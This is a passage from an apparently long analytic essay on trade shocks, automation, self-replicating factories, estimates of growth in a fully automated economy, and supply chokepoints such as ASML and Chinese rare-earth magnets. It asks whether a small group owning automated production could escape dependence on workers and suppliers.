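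The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, according to Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, so economists have since been able to see whether people recovered. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked census and employment records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They report effects for a place whose exposure was one standard deviation higher than another's, and measure them as a share of the working-age population in 2000:

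| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs | +0.5 points | +3.5 points |

By 2019, the more exposed places had more than replaced their lost factory jobs, but Autor and colleagues found that young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for almost all of the recovery. The former factory workers stayed in the same towns as they aged and never fully regained their lost earnings. Because the population had also grown, the share of working-age people with a job was still about one percentage point lower than in less exposed places.

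In towns that lost factories to offshoring, most of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. Under full automation, machines could do this work too, so people in a town that lost its factory would have no other employers to turn to, and neither would the next generation.

Trade also gave people abroad money to spend. Autor and colleagues note that job losses from Chinese competition were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which greatly increased their exports to China. In Japan, places whose industries faced the largest growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because firms there could buy Chinese parts and export more. American workers benefited less because US exports to China grew much less than imports from China. An owner who used automated production only for herself would pay no foreign workers and buy nothing from anyone, so displaced workers could not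 find new jobs supplying her or workers abroad.

### Trade, machines and pay

The effects of offshoring and machines on American pay are hard to separate. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) found that the payroll share, the part of business income that goes to employees' pay, was 3.9 percentage points lower in 2010–12 than its average from 1948 to 1987. The share fell more in industries where import exposure rose more, and that relationship could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 points.

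Elsby and colleagues found little support for the theory that cheaper equipment had led firms to replace workers. The labour share fell faster in the 2000s, but capital per worker did not grow faster. The payroll share also did not fall most in the industries where equipment prices had risen least. Their leading explanation is that American firms offshored the most labour-intensive stages of production, as in the $100 example above. But their evidence is a correlation across industries, and an industry under pressure from imports may also automate to survive.

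In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) compared how wages changed between 1980 and 2016 across 500 groups of American workers, divided by characteristics such as age and education. They attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the change in relative wages to wage declines among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Their measure of lost tasks mainly captures automation, but also some offshoring.

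The two results can both be true, because Elsby and his colleagues asked how businesses divided their income between employees and others, while Acemoglu and Restrepo asked why some groups of workers fell behind other groups. *The China Syndrome* offers some support for each. Besides the effect of imports, Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing employment fell by about a quarter of a percentage point more for every additional point of local employment in routine jobs. An index of how easily local jobs could move abroad did not predict the decline, although it measures which jobs could move rather than which did. Offshoring and automation have both already hurt workers at home, so offshoring is not a harmless alternative to automation.

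### Apple in China

Apple designs iPhones in California and pays other companies to assemble them, chiefly the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which does much of the work in China. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (Kenneth Kraemer, Greg Linden and Jason Dedrick, 2011) estimated that less than 2 percent of an iPhone's price in 2010 went to workers in China, while Apple kept more than half as profit. Apple sold so many phones that this small share still supported hundreds of thousands of jobs.

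Apple's need for factory workers became obvious in late 2022 at Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou, which employed about 200,000 people and assembled most of the more expensive iPhones. After an outbreak of COVID-19 in October, many workers fled the plant and its quarantine rules, some on foot. Foxconn offered large bonuses to keep workers and attract replacements. In November, new recruits protested over their pay and living conditions and clashed with police, and Foxconn offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) to those willing to leave. Apple warned customers that they would wait longer for new phones. Its revenue for the last three months of the year fell 5 percent, which it blamed partly on the supply disruption.

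The Foxconn workers had no union able to bargain independently, and most did not set out to pressure Apple. But because production stopped without them, they forced Foxconn to offer more money and affected Apple's sales. In a fully automated version of the plant, an outbreak would not have emptied the assembly lines.

People in China also learned from the work. In *Apple in China* (2025), the journalist Patrick McGee reports that, by Apple's count, at least 28 million workers were trained since 2008. Apple's engineers spent long periods in suppliers' factories teaching them to make parts to very fine tolerances, and some of those suppliers later sold to Chinese phone brands that compete with Apple. If Apple had owned machines that did everything, it could have kept far more of this knowledge to itself, though competitors might still have learned some of it by taking the machines apart.

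The Chinese state also gained leverage. In 2017, Apple removed from its Chinese store apps that let users get around internet censorship, and in 2018 it moved Chinese customers' cloud data to a company owned by a provincial government. Apple said it had to follow local law. How much of this compliance came from its need for Chinese factories is unclear, because China is also one of its largest markets. An owner of automated production would not need the market or the workers, but the host government could still cut off the site or seize it. Apple has since expanded assembly in India, which reduces its dependence on China and gives Indian workers and officials some of the same leverage.

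### Why poorer countries might stop catching up

Poor countries have benefited greatly when companies offshored production to them. Much of East Asia grew richer by exporting manufactured goods, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. Factories gave people jobs and training. Exports brought in foreign currency to pay for imports, and governments gained tax revenue. Advisers once told South Korea that its advantage lay in growing rice. Its government chose industry instead, and its firms moved from simple goods to more complicated ones.

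Offshoring brought factories to poor countries because their labour was cheap. If machines could do the same work for less, a company would have little reason to build a factory in a poor country or teach anyone there to run it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that poor countries could stop catching up with rich countries' living standards, or even fall further behind. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel observe that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because they could import equipment and techniques that made underused workers more productive. Under full automation, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with.

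Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show how a poor country can lose even when the world gets richer. World output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the capital share. The poor country has only labour, which it uses to make goods for export. An invention that lets capital take over some tasks raises α. Output goes up, but workers receive a smaller share of it.

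With two units of capital for each unit of labour, raising α from one-third to 0.4 increases output by 4.7 percent but reduces labour income by 5.7 percent, and the poor country's income falls with it. With eight units of capital for each unit of labour, the same change raises output by 15 percent and labour income by 3 percent, because a shortage of workers had been limiting production. The result depends on how much capital the world already has. Owners may also build more capital over time, which eventually makes workers better off in this two-input model, but that gain disappears if machines can replace workers completely.

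Within one country, a government could tax the people who gain and compensate those who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this on a large scale between countries. They worry most about crowded countries that sell manufactured goods and buy food, where a fall in export income could leave people hungry.

A country can fall behind in relative terms without staying poor, however. Suppose a rich country has 50 times as much capital per person as a poor one, and the machines in both double every year, the rate at which Binder calculates a fully automated economy could grow. The ratio would stay at 50 to 1, but the poor country would reach the rich country's starting level in less than six years. To do so, it would need to own machines that could copy themselves and to reinvest most of their output, leaving its people to live on the rest. If a small group controlled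 the technology and refused to sell it, the poor country could not start growing this way.

### Countries with valuable resources

A country with copper or good sites for solar power would still have something to offer the owners of machines. Trammell and Patel mention that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. If automated production greatly increased demand for energy and minerals, countries like these could keep growing without cheap labour.

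How far this would help depends on whether resources become scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz find that in the extreme case where machines substitute perfectly for workers but still need natural resources, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of those resources. Natural resources now earn less than 5 percent of world income (5 percent of world GDP is about $5.5 trillion a year). Trammell and Korinek doubt that this share will rise soon, noting that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and that many of the metals used in electronics are present in low concentrations throughout the crust. Resource income could still grow a great deal if total output grew, but some countries would receive far more of it than others.

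A resource does not necessarily belong to the people who live near it. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Even where the state controls the resources, rulers may keep the income, as in Equatorial Guinea. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI might help the world use less oil, which would hurt countries that depend on selling it. Resource wealth is therefore an exception to the end of catch-up growth for only some countries. It also replaces a source of income that required the work of millions of people with one that may require very few.

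### Three hard cases

An American company might open a nearly unmanned factory in Malaysia, where 30 technicians look after machines that do the work of 3,000 people. The factory's location makes this offshoring, but it brings Malaysia few jobs. The company still buys chips, spare parts and electricity from firms with many employees, who could stop the factory by stopping work. These employees have some of the leverage that assembly workers would have had. Malaysia can tax the factory's profits, but it may find the factory harder to keep than one that depends on local workers. Trammell and Patel expect factories that need no local skills to be able to go almost anywhere. The factory would become part of direct automated production only if the company's machines also made its parts, power and replacement machines.

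A foreign-owned mine with few local workers is different because the ore cannot move. The company may fly in engineers and run driverless trucks, and people in the nearest village may have no more leverage over it than they would over a fully automated mine. Their government has much more, since it can refuse a licence or demand a larger payment. The company could therefore need almost nothing from the villagers while still depending heavily on officials in the capital and on the overseas manufacturers that buy its ore.

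Robots operated remotely by low-paid workers overseas may look like automation to a customer. But a worker in Manila who guides a robot through a warehouse in Texas is doing offshored work, even though the goods never leave Texas. She earns a wage and learns the job, and she and her colleagues could stop the warehouse by logging off together. Her bargaining position may be weak if the company can hire operators in many other countries within a day. It could weaken further, because recordings of her movements can help train software to do the job without her. Operators who foresaw this could demand a share of the later profits, but they would have to do so while the company still needed them.

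## Whether machines could run and reproduce an industrial economy

The argument for concern starts from the premise that machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. No factory does this today, but engineers have worked out what a factory would need to copy itself, and Binder has used government statistics to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

### NASA's lunar factory

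In 1979, a group advising NASA considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. An ordinary factory of that size would need 6,000 years, but one that first built copies of itself would need less than 20. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recount that NASA's head, Robert Frosch, pressed a summer study in 1980 to take up the idea. Four of the participants then left their assigned team to design a factory that could copy itself.

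In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) propose a 100-ton "seed" that would land on the Moon and grow using only local materials. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical works, which would use acid to extract metals and other elements. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into wire, electronics and parts made of aluminium, steel and cast rock. Other robots would assemble the parts into machines under a roof of solar cells that supplied the power. Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimate that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components in a year, enough to copy itself.

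They also calculate that after 18 years of growth the factory could make more than 4 billion tons of goods a year, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. This assumes that every new machine helps build the next one as soon as it is finished. If each 100-ton factory instead spent a full year building one copy by itself, output after 18 years would be about 13 million tons. That is still a huge amount from 100 tons of equipment, but it is 300 times less than the first estimate, so such forecasts depend heavily on small assumptions about how machines share the work.

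Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA's new leaders chose not to fund the plan. *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph on the moon*, another proposal for self-replicating machinery, points out that living things can copy themselves but that nobody had yet built a machine that could.

### Why the last few percent are hardest

A production system's closure is the fraction of its parts and inputs that it can make itself. To test whether closure is complete, Freitas and Zachary imagine breaking a factory down into its components. If the factory can't make every one, it can't fully reproduce itself. It also has to make enough of each part quickly enough, generate its own power and control all the work.

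*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* counts a manufacturing economy as self-replicating if it makes all of its own structure, even if people operate it by remote control. This definition suits an engineer who wants to know whether the machinery can multiply, but such an economy would still depend on its operators. Freitas and Gilbreath thought that a completely autonomous lunar factory was possible in principle, but that it might be inefficient without a few people on site to deal with unforeseen problems.

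Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable, although for factories that did not copy themselves. Earth would supply the rest as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Lacking even a few percent of parts by weight can halt production. If every robot needs a chip, a factory that makes everything except chips can't make a working robot after deliveries stop.

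Closing the gap is hard partly because making a missing part usually requires a new machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds half a new kind to the list on average. The designer has to add 500 kinds, then 250 to make those, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each kind adds nine-tenths of a new kind, the total is 10,000. If each adds one or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary were confident that the list ends, because the world's existing industry makes all of its own machines. They did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, which matters a great deal to a small group that wants to own one.

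Rare ingredients are another difficulty. Freitas and Zachary measure it with an extraction ratio, the mass of raw soil that the factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the product's weight, I is its share of the soil's weight, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical works recovers. If a metal makes up 10 percent of a robot and 5 percent of the soil, and 93 percent of it is recovered, R is about 2, so each kilogram of robot requires about two kilograms of soil. If another metal makes up only 0.1 percent of the robot but one part per million of the soil, R is 1,075 at the same recovery rate, and the factory has to process more than a ton of soil to get the gram of metal needed for each kilogram of robot.

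Freitas and Zachary did this calculation for lunar soil with three different estimates of what the factory's output would contain.

| Basis for the estimate | Chemical elements | Soil per kg of output for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| US consumption of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industrial consumption, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil gave more than 90 percent closure, so nearly all the effort went into the last tenth. Freitas and Zachary concluded that importing the final 5 to 10 percent might well be cheaper than making it. The table also shows how much a designer could gain by choosing common elements. Ores on Earth are far richer than lunar soil, so the figures don't apply directly to Earth. But few tracts of land contain everything modern industry uses, so an owner who wanted full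 closure would have to find substitutes, accept worse machines or control many sites.

### Calculating how fast machines could multiply

An economy with full closure could copy itself, but doing so could take six months or sixty years. The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series, Binder calculates this rate from American input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others.

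He begins with a list of how much each industry produces in a year, written x. Three tables of numbers then describe what that production requires:

- A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel that goes into a car.
- D gives the spending needed to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, again per dollar of output.
- B gives the stock of capital that each industry must have in place per dollar of yearly output.

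If nobody consumes anything, whatever is left after the first two requirements can go into new capital. An economy in which every industry grows at the same rate g needs new capital equal to g times its existing stock. Setting the two equal gives

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is the surplus of each good, and the right side is the amount of each good that expansion requires.

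The growth rate g is simple to calculate for an economy with a single industry. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 6 cents of equipment, leaving 44 cents. If producing a dollar of output a year takes 70 cents of capital, then g is 0.44 / 0.70, or 0.63 a year. At that rate, compounded continuously, the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

Adding a second industry shows why the mix of output matters. Suppose one industry makes machines and the other makes materials. Each dollar of machines made in a year uses up 50 cents of materials and requires 50 cents of installed machines. Each dollar of materials uses up 20 cents of materials and requires a dollar of installed machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The fastest-growing economy then makes $62.50 of materials for every $100 of machines, using a stock of machines worth $112.50. Of the new machines,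 $11.25 replace worn-out ones and the other $88.75 expand the stock by 79 percent a year. Making more materials than this would leave some unused, and making less would leave machine factories idle.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 American industries and finds a mix very different from today's. Construction rises from 4.7 percent of output to 19.5 percent, and machinery from 1.1 percent to 17.1 percent. Making robots takes only 1.4 percent and running data centres 0.5 percent. He warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would change as the economy did. Still, most of the work of multiplying machines would be building, metalworking and toolmaking, so this kind of growth could begin without machines replacing doctors or babysitters.

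### A doubling time of about a year

Assuming free labour and plants that run the same hours as now, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, close to the one-industry example. He then adds the costs of a real automated economy one at a time. The table gives his yearly growth rates and the doubling times they imply. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Plants staffed round the clock, with normal downtime | Plants running every hour of the week |
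|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

His main result is therefore a doubling time of 9 months to 1.2 years, assuming nothing is consumed. If plants run the same hours as they do today, the same calculation gives about a year and a half.

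In Binder's model, robots and computers slow growth only a little because he expects them to be cheap. He assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. His computing costs depend on an estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. In his results, a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so the economy doubles in a year and a half instead of 11 months, though he later wrote that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. This more expensive case also looks less pessimistic given that he puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

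Metals would probably not stop the expansion, although copper could become a problem. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be mining ore with about 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are dispersed in ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is far more plentiful and can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

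Energy is a bigger obstacle. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. When Binder replaces fossil fuels completely, the growth rate before construction delays falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, so the 14-month doubling time is probably too short for an economy without fossil fuels. In August 2026 he put the doubling time of such an economy closer to two years than one. His solar figure also assumed only four hours of battery storage, which he agreed was far too little after a reader objected.

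Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. A factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that could otherwise have doubled in that time. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months is ambitious, since most factories take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

### How much the owners consume

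An economy grows more slowly if people consume part of what it makes. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months. He expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, one that does so will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

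This reasoning applies more strongly to a small group of owners. A few thousand people would struggle to consume half the output of a large industrial economy, unless they wanted monuments or armies, so they could reinvest nearly everything and still live lavishly. A democracy that used the same machines to feed and house millions of people would have to give up some growth. Its citizens might reasonably choose to do so, but this would put the democracy at a disadvantage when competing with a less generous owner.

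Today's economy is also far from the mix of production that grows fastest, because it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation arrived, and another two to double again. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors start a separate automated sector and supply it with goods from the existing economy. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent. With American GDP at around $30 trillion, 0.1 percent is $30 billion a year, which several existing companies could afford. But this version assumes that the new sector has complete closure and grows at its full rate from the first day, however small it is.

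### Faster methods and the energy limit

Binder's figures come from American production methods of 2017, which companies had designed around human workers. Later in the series, he asks what would change if robots did the work using existing or past methods. Firms could do without offices, canteens and payroll departments, and bring average plants closer to the standard of the best. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work after the economy has grown so much that the machine hardly matters. Together, these changes raise his estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

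American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, so it now needs more capital for each dollar of output. Binder finds that the self-reproduction rate, calculated as if labour were free, has fallen by more than half since 1947. Some older methods would therefore suit an automated economy in which robot labour was almost free. A steel mill of the late 1940s, for example, needed more workers and less machinery than a modern one.

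With better technology, the energy supply sets the limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy for another panel, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can expand its energy supply. In Binder's calculations for an economy powered by today's solar farms, electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, much longer than any other industry he examined. He then sketches a very light solar power system built to last only a year. Its energy supply could double every ten days to a month, counting the factories that would make it. Nobody has built this system, and it relies on a kind of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. Binder also thinks that robots, vehicles and chips, with their long supply chains, might hold growth back more than energy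 does.

### Another route to the same estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers. A warehouse worker, for example, might wear a camera and an earpiece and get constant advice on the job. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. Next, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots, doubling their number in about a year. Eventually, very small machines could double in number in days or weeks. The evidence given for this last stage is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that fast reproduction is physically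 possible but not that machines could achieve it.

During the first stage, production would need more manual workers than before, so they might have considerable leverage even after AI had replaced most office work. But, like the remote operator in Manila, they would also produce recordings that could help train their replacements.

Davidson and Hadshar reach their one-year estimate in two ways. The first uses the output of American manufacturing, which in 2022 was worth a little under half of the sector's physical capital. This suggests that the capital could be reproduced in about two years, or less with better management. The second compares a robot's cost with the wages it would save. A $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to a year or two, and cheaper engineering shortens it to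 about one. Their agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because they credit him with helping to suggest the first method. They describe the whole note as rough.

### What the calculation leaves out

Binder assumes full automation and asks what follows. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that this work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder would probably accept much of that, since he reads economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, and concedes that they may be right.

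Binder also assumes that any industry can grow in proportion to what the economy spends on it. Readers of the first essay disputed this for semiconductors. One had expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because they are extremely complicated to make and new plants take years to build. Binder replied that chips were a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, and that the economy could make up for long delays by expanding the chip industry early. The reader answered that it was unclear whether more money could speed up such a complex industry, and that the bottleneck might appear only after several doublings. Binder suggested that factories could quickly expand production of simpler chips even if the most advanced were hard to scale, but acknowledged he had not studied the question in detail.

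An industry that accounts for a small share of spending can still limit how fast production grows. Suppose every new machine needs a fixed number of chips, and chip output can't grow by more than 20 percent a year. Once chip stocks ran out, the output of new machines could grow no faster than that and would take almost four years to double, even if chips made up only 1 percent of costs. The strongest objection is that machines don't need a fixed number of advanced chips, since designers could use older ones or run several machines from one computer. Whether this would be enough depends on how much computing a capable robot needs, which nobody knows yet.

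Minimum plant sizes create a similar problem for a small economy. Binder's equation leaves them out, so an economy one-millionth the size of America's would grow just as fast, with every industry shrunk in proportion. Even the designers of the 100-ton lunar seed faced a minimum size, because the smallest practical acid plant of the kind they wanted weighed about a ton. A company can't build a millionth of a chip plant, so a small owner would have to start with far more capacity in some industries than it could use, or buy from outside.

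The input-output tables also describe a whole country's industries, and no one owns all 398 of them. Binder shows how fast the combined system could grow if every industry supplied every other. If one supplier refused, an owner of the other 397 might not be able to grow at all.

### The last human tasks

Some jobs in production may be very hard to automate, but Binder argues that this would slow growth less than people expect. Suppose an economy has 100 workers spread evenly across 20 tasks, and machines take over 19 of those tasks. Five workers already do the remaining task, and the other 95 can join them. With all 100 doing it, the economy can produce 20 times as much before it runs out of people. If output doubled every 1.2 years, reaching that level would take about five years, and Binder expects that machines would probably be able to do the remaining task by then.

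The twentyfold increase in production depends on people being able to switch to the remaining task. They could do this easily if the task is cleaning up spills or checking labels. If it is adjusting the instruments in a chip plant, training may take years, and many people may never be good at it. Production would then stop growing long before it reached that level.

Until machines can do the last task, the people who do it could stop all production. They would have far more leverage if the job took ten years to learn than if any of the 95 displaced workers could learn it in a week. The owner would therefore have good reasons to simplify the work, train extra people or stockpile what the workers produced. To keep their leverage, the workers would do better to organise across the whole occupation than to rely on their skill alone.

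The specialists' leverage over an owner would not necessarily help anyone else. An owner who needed 1,000 specialists could make them rich and ignore everybody outside the group. The specialists might use their position to demand something for the public, as some past strikers have, but they might also come to see themselves as part of the elite. How long their leverage lasted would also depend on the task. A plant might stop within minutes if nobody supervised a dangerous reaction, but it could run for months without an annual inspection.

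Freitas and Gilbreath foresaw that some jobs might never suit machines, and that factories might have to be redesigned to avoid those jobs or keep people permanently to do them. Redesign is often the easier way to remove a human task. For example, companies replaced gas lamps with electric ones, so they didn't need a robot that could climb a pole and light a gas lamp. So if a task is hard to automate today, that is only limited evidence that production will always need someone to do it.

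### How close existing machines come

Freitas and Gilbreath listed steps towards a fully general factory. The first was a system that could duplicate itself from ready-made parts. Later systems would start from processed materials such as metal stock, and then from raw materials alone. Nearly unmanned factories have existed for decades, but they are near the beginning of this sequence.

Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots. The company expected the plant to produce $70 million of equipment in its first year with 100 supervisors, and $300 million a year within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Robots have helped build robots ever since, but such a plant still depends on suppliers with many employees.

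In the 1970s, an even more ambitious Japanese study of unmanned manufacturing, supported by the government, proposed a plant in which ten people would replace about 750, and listed self-reproduction among its goals. No plant has yet reproduced itself. One reason is that machines have long been strong and precise but could not see or plan well, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Binder thinks AI is removing this obstacle, and points to robots that can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These robots show that control has improved, but their tasks are much easier than repairing a furnace.

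Mining has automated more than many industries. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks at its iron mines in Western Australia in 2008 and began running ore trains without drivers in 2018. Staff supervise the operations from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company still employs thousands of people in the state to plan the mines, maintain equipment and handle whatever the machines can't. A mine also suits automation fairly well because the company controls the roads and can keep other people out of the way.

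The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, according to Forethought. At the growth rate that the International Federation of Robotics reported for 2025, the next doubling would take about eight years, so the rapid multiplication that Binder describes has not begun. These figures don't refute his estimate, because people still build, install and program the robots, and buyers want only as many as they can use. Humanoid robots are still rare and at an even earlier stage.

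Prices of humanoid robots are a poor guide to progress. Binder mentions a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree for about $13,500, and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-sized Optimus. A low price matters little if the robot can't do the job, and a target may not be met. Better evidence would be how many hours robots work in ordinary factories without help, how often they break down, and whether customers who have tried a few later buy hundreds.

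The share of a machine's cost that pays for human work, including the wages of everyone who made its parts and materials, can help show whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself, which a count of robots can't. Suppose a $100,000 machine tool requires $20,000 of wages at the factory that assembles it and $30,000 more among suppliers, miners and truck drivers. Half its cost is then labour, even if the assembly hall is almost empty. Davidson and Hadshar put the labour share of the cost of making physical capital at very roughly half. A steady fall in that share across machinery, construction and metals would be strong evidence that machines were taking over their own reproduction. Even if the share fell to 1 percent, however, the people who earned that 1 percent might still be able to halt production.

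## Whether a small group could get free of suppliers and rivals

An economy can be self-sufficient even if nobody in it is. The world economy, for example, buys nothing from outside, but every firm in it buys from others. An owner is self-sufficient only if she controls every industry her machines need or can replace any supplier that refuses to sell.

The owner also has to deal with rivals. A competitor who copied her machines might grow faster, outbid her for minerals or arm himself. Relying on suppliers makes this problem harder, because trading for scarce parts gives other people money and a look at her technology. If she stopped trading, she would have to make everything herself.

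### What one missing part can cost

A chokepoint is an essential input with one supplier or very few. Its price depends less on what it costs to make than on what the buyer would lose without it. Suppose an owner's machines can turn $600 million of ordinary inputs into $1,000 million of goods a year, but only with a special component that costs its supplier $10 million to make, less than 2 percent of total costs. Without the component, the owner buys nothing and makes nothing, so a deal is worth 1,000 − 600 − 10 = $390 million a year to the two sides together. If they split that equally, the supplier is paid $205 million, which covers its $10 million cost and leaves $195 million in profit.

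| Situation | Price of the component | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative exists | $205 million | $195 million |
| The owner has already spent $400 million on the other inputs | $405 million | −$5 million |
| A substitute is available for $60 million | $35 million | $365 million |

In the second row, the owner can't get her $400 million back if the talks fail. She therefore has more to lose, and the supplier can charge so much that she ends the year with a loss. Carvalho describes this hold-up problem for AI suppliers. In the third row, having an expensive substitute available saves her $170 million, even though she never buys it.

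Several chokepoints are worse for the owner than one. If she and nine suppliers could each stop production, an equal split would leave her with a tenth of the gains. She therefore has a strong reason to remove chokepoints, but removing eight of the nine would still leave her with only half.

An equal split assumes that both sides can wait equally long. A supplier would have to accept less if it had no other customers, or if its buyer had stockpiled two years of components and was already working on a replacement.

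### ASML's lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says this monopoly gives the Netherlands leverage in dealings with larger countries. The machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce the light, and extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it onto the chip. The newest model costs close to $400 million.

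ASML charges much less than one would expect from the first row of the table. Its gross margin in 2024 was about 51 percent, so its customers paid roughly twice what its products and services cost to provide, before research and overheads. Only a handful of companies buy its most advanced machines, and ASML needs those customers too. Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC helped pay for the technology in 2012 by buying ASML shares. If ASML charged them too much, they would have a reason to fund a competitor.

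ASML also has its own chokepoints, since it depends on Zeiss for mirrors and on its subsidiary in San Diego for the light source. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules cover some chip equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. An owner who wanted ASML's machines might therefore need the consent of the company, the Dutch government and the American government.

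### China's rare-earth magnets

Most robots and electric cars use motors with rare-earth magnets, which are very strong for their weight. According to International Energy Agency figures, in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used for magnets, refined about 90 percent and made more than 90 percent of the magnets. These magnets are cheap compared with the machines that use them. If a robot contained three kilograms at $100 a kilogram, they would be 1 percent of the cost of Binder's $30,000 robot body.

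In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them. Shipments fell sharply while officials worked through the applications, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May for lack of magnets. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the rules had affected production of its Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use.

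China announced much broader rules that October. They covered five more elements and would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export some goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met later that month, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026. It kept the April licensing system, though some Chinese magnet makers received broader licences in December 2025. The truce let robot makers abroad buy magnets more easily, but Chinese officials could still refuse permission.

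Other countries know how to make these magnets, so this chokepoint is easier to remove than ASML's, but removing it still takes years. After China restricted sales to Japan in 2010, Japan needed about a decade to cut its reliance on Chinese rare earths from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. The American company MP Materials plans to open a large magnet plant in 2028 with government support. A robot maker could also use motors without rare earths, but these tend to be heavier, which is a bigger drawback in a robot's arm than in a car.

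### How much leverage countries get

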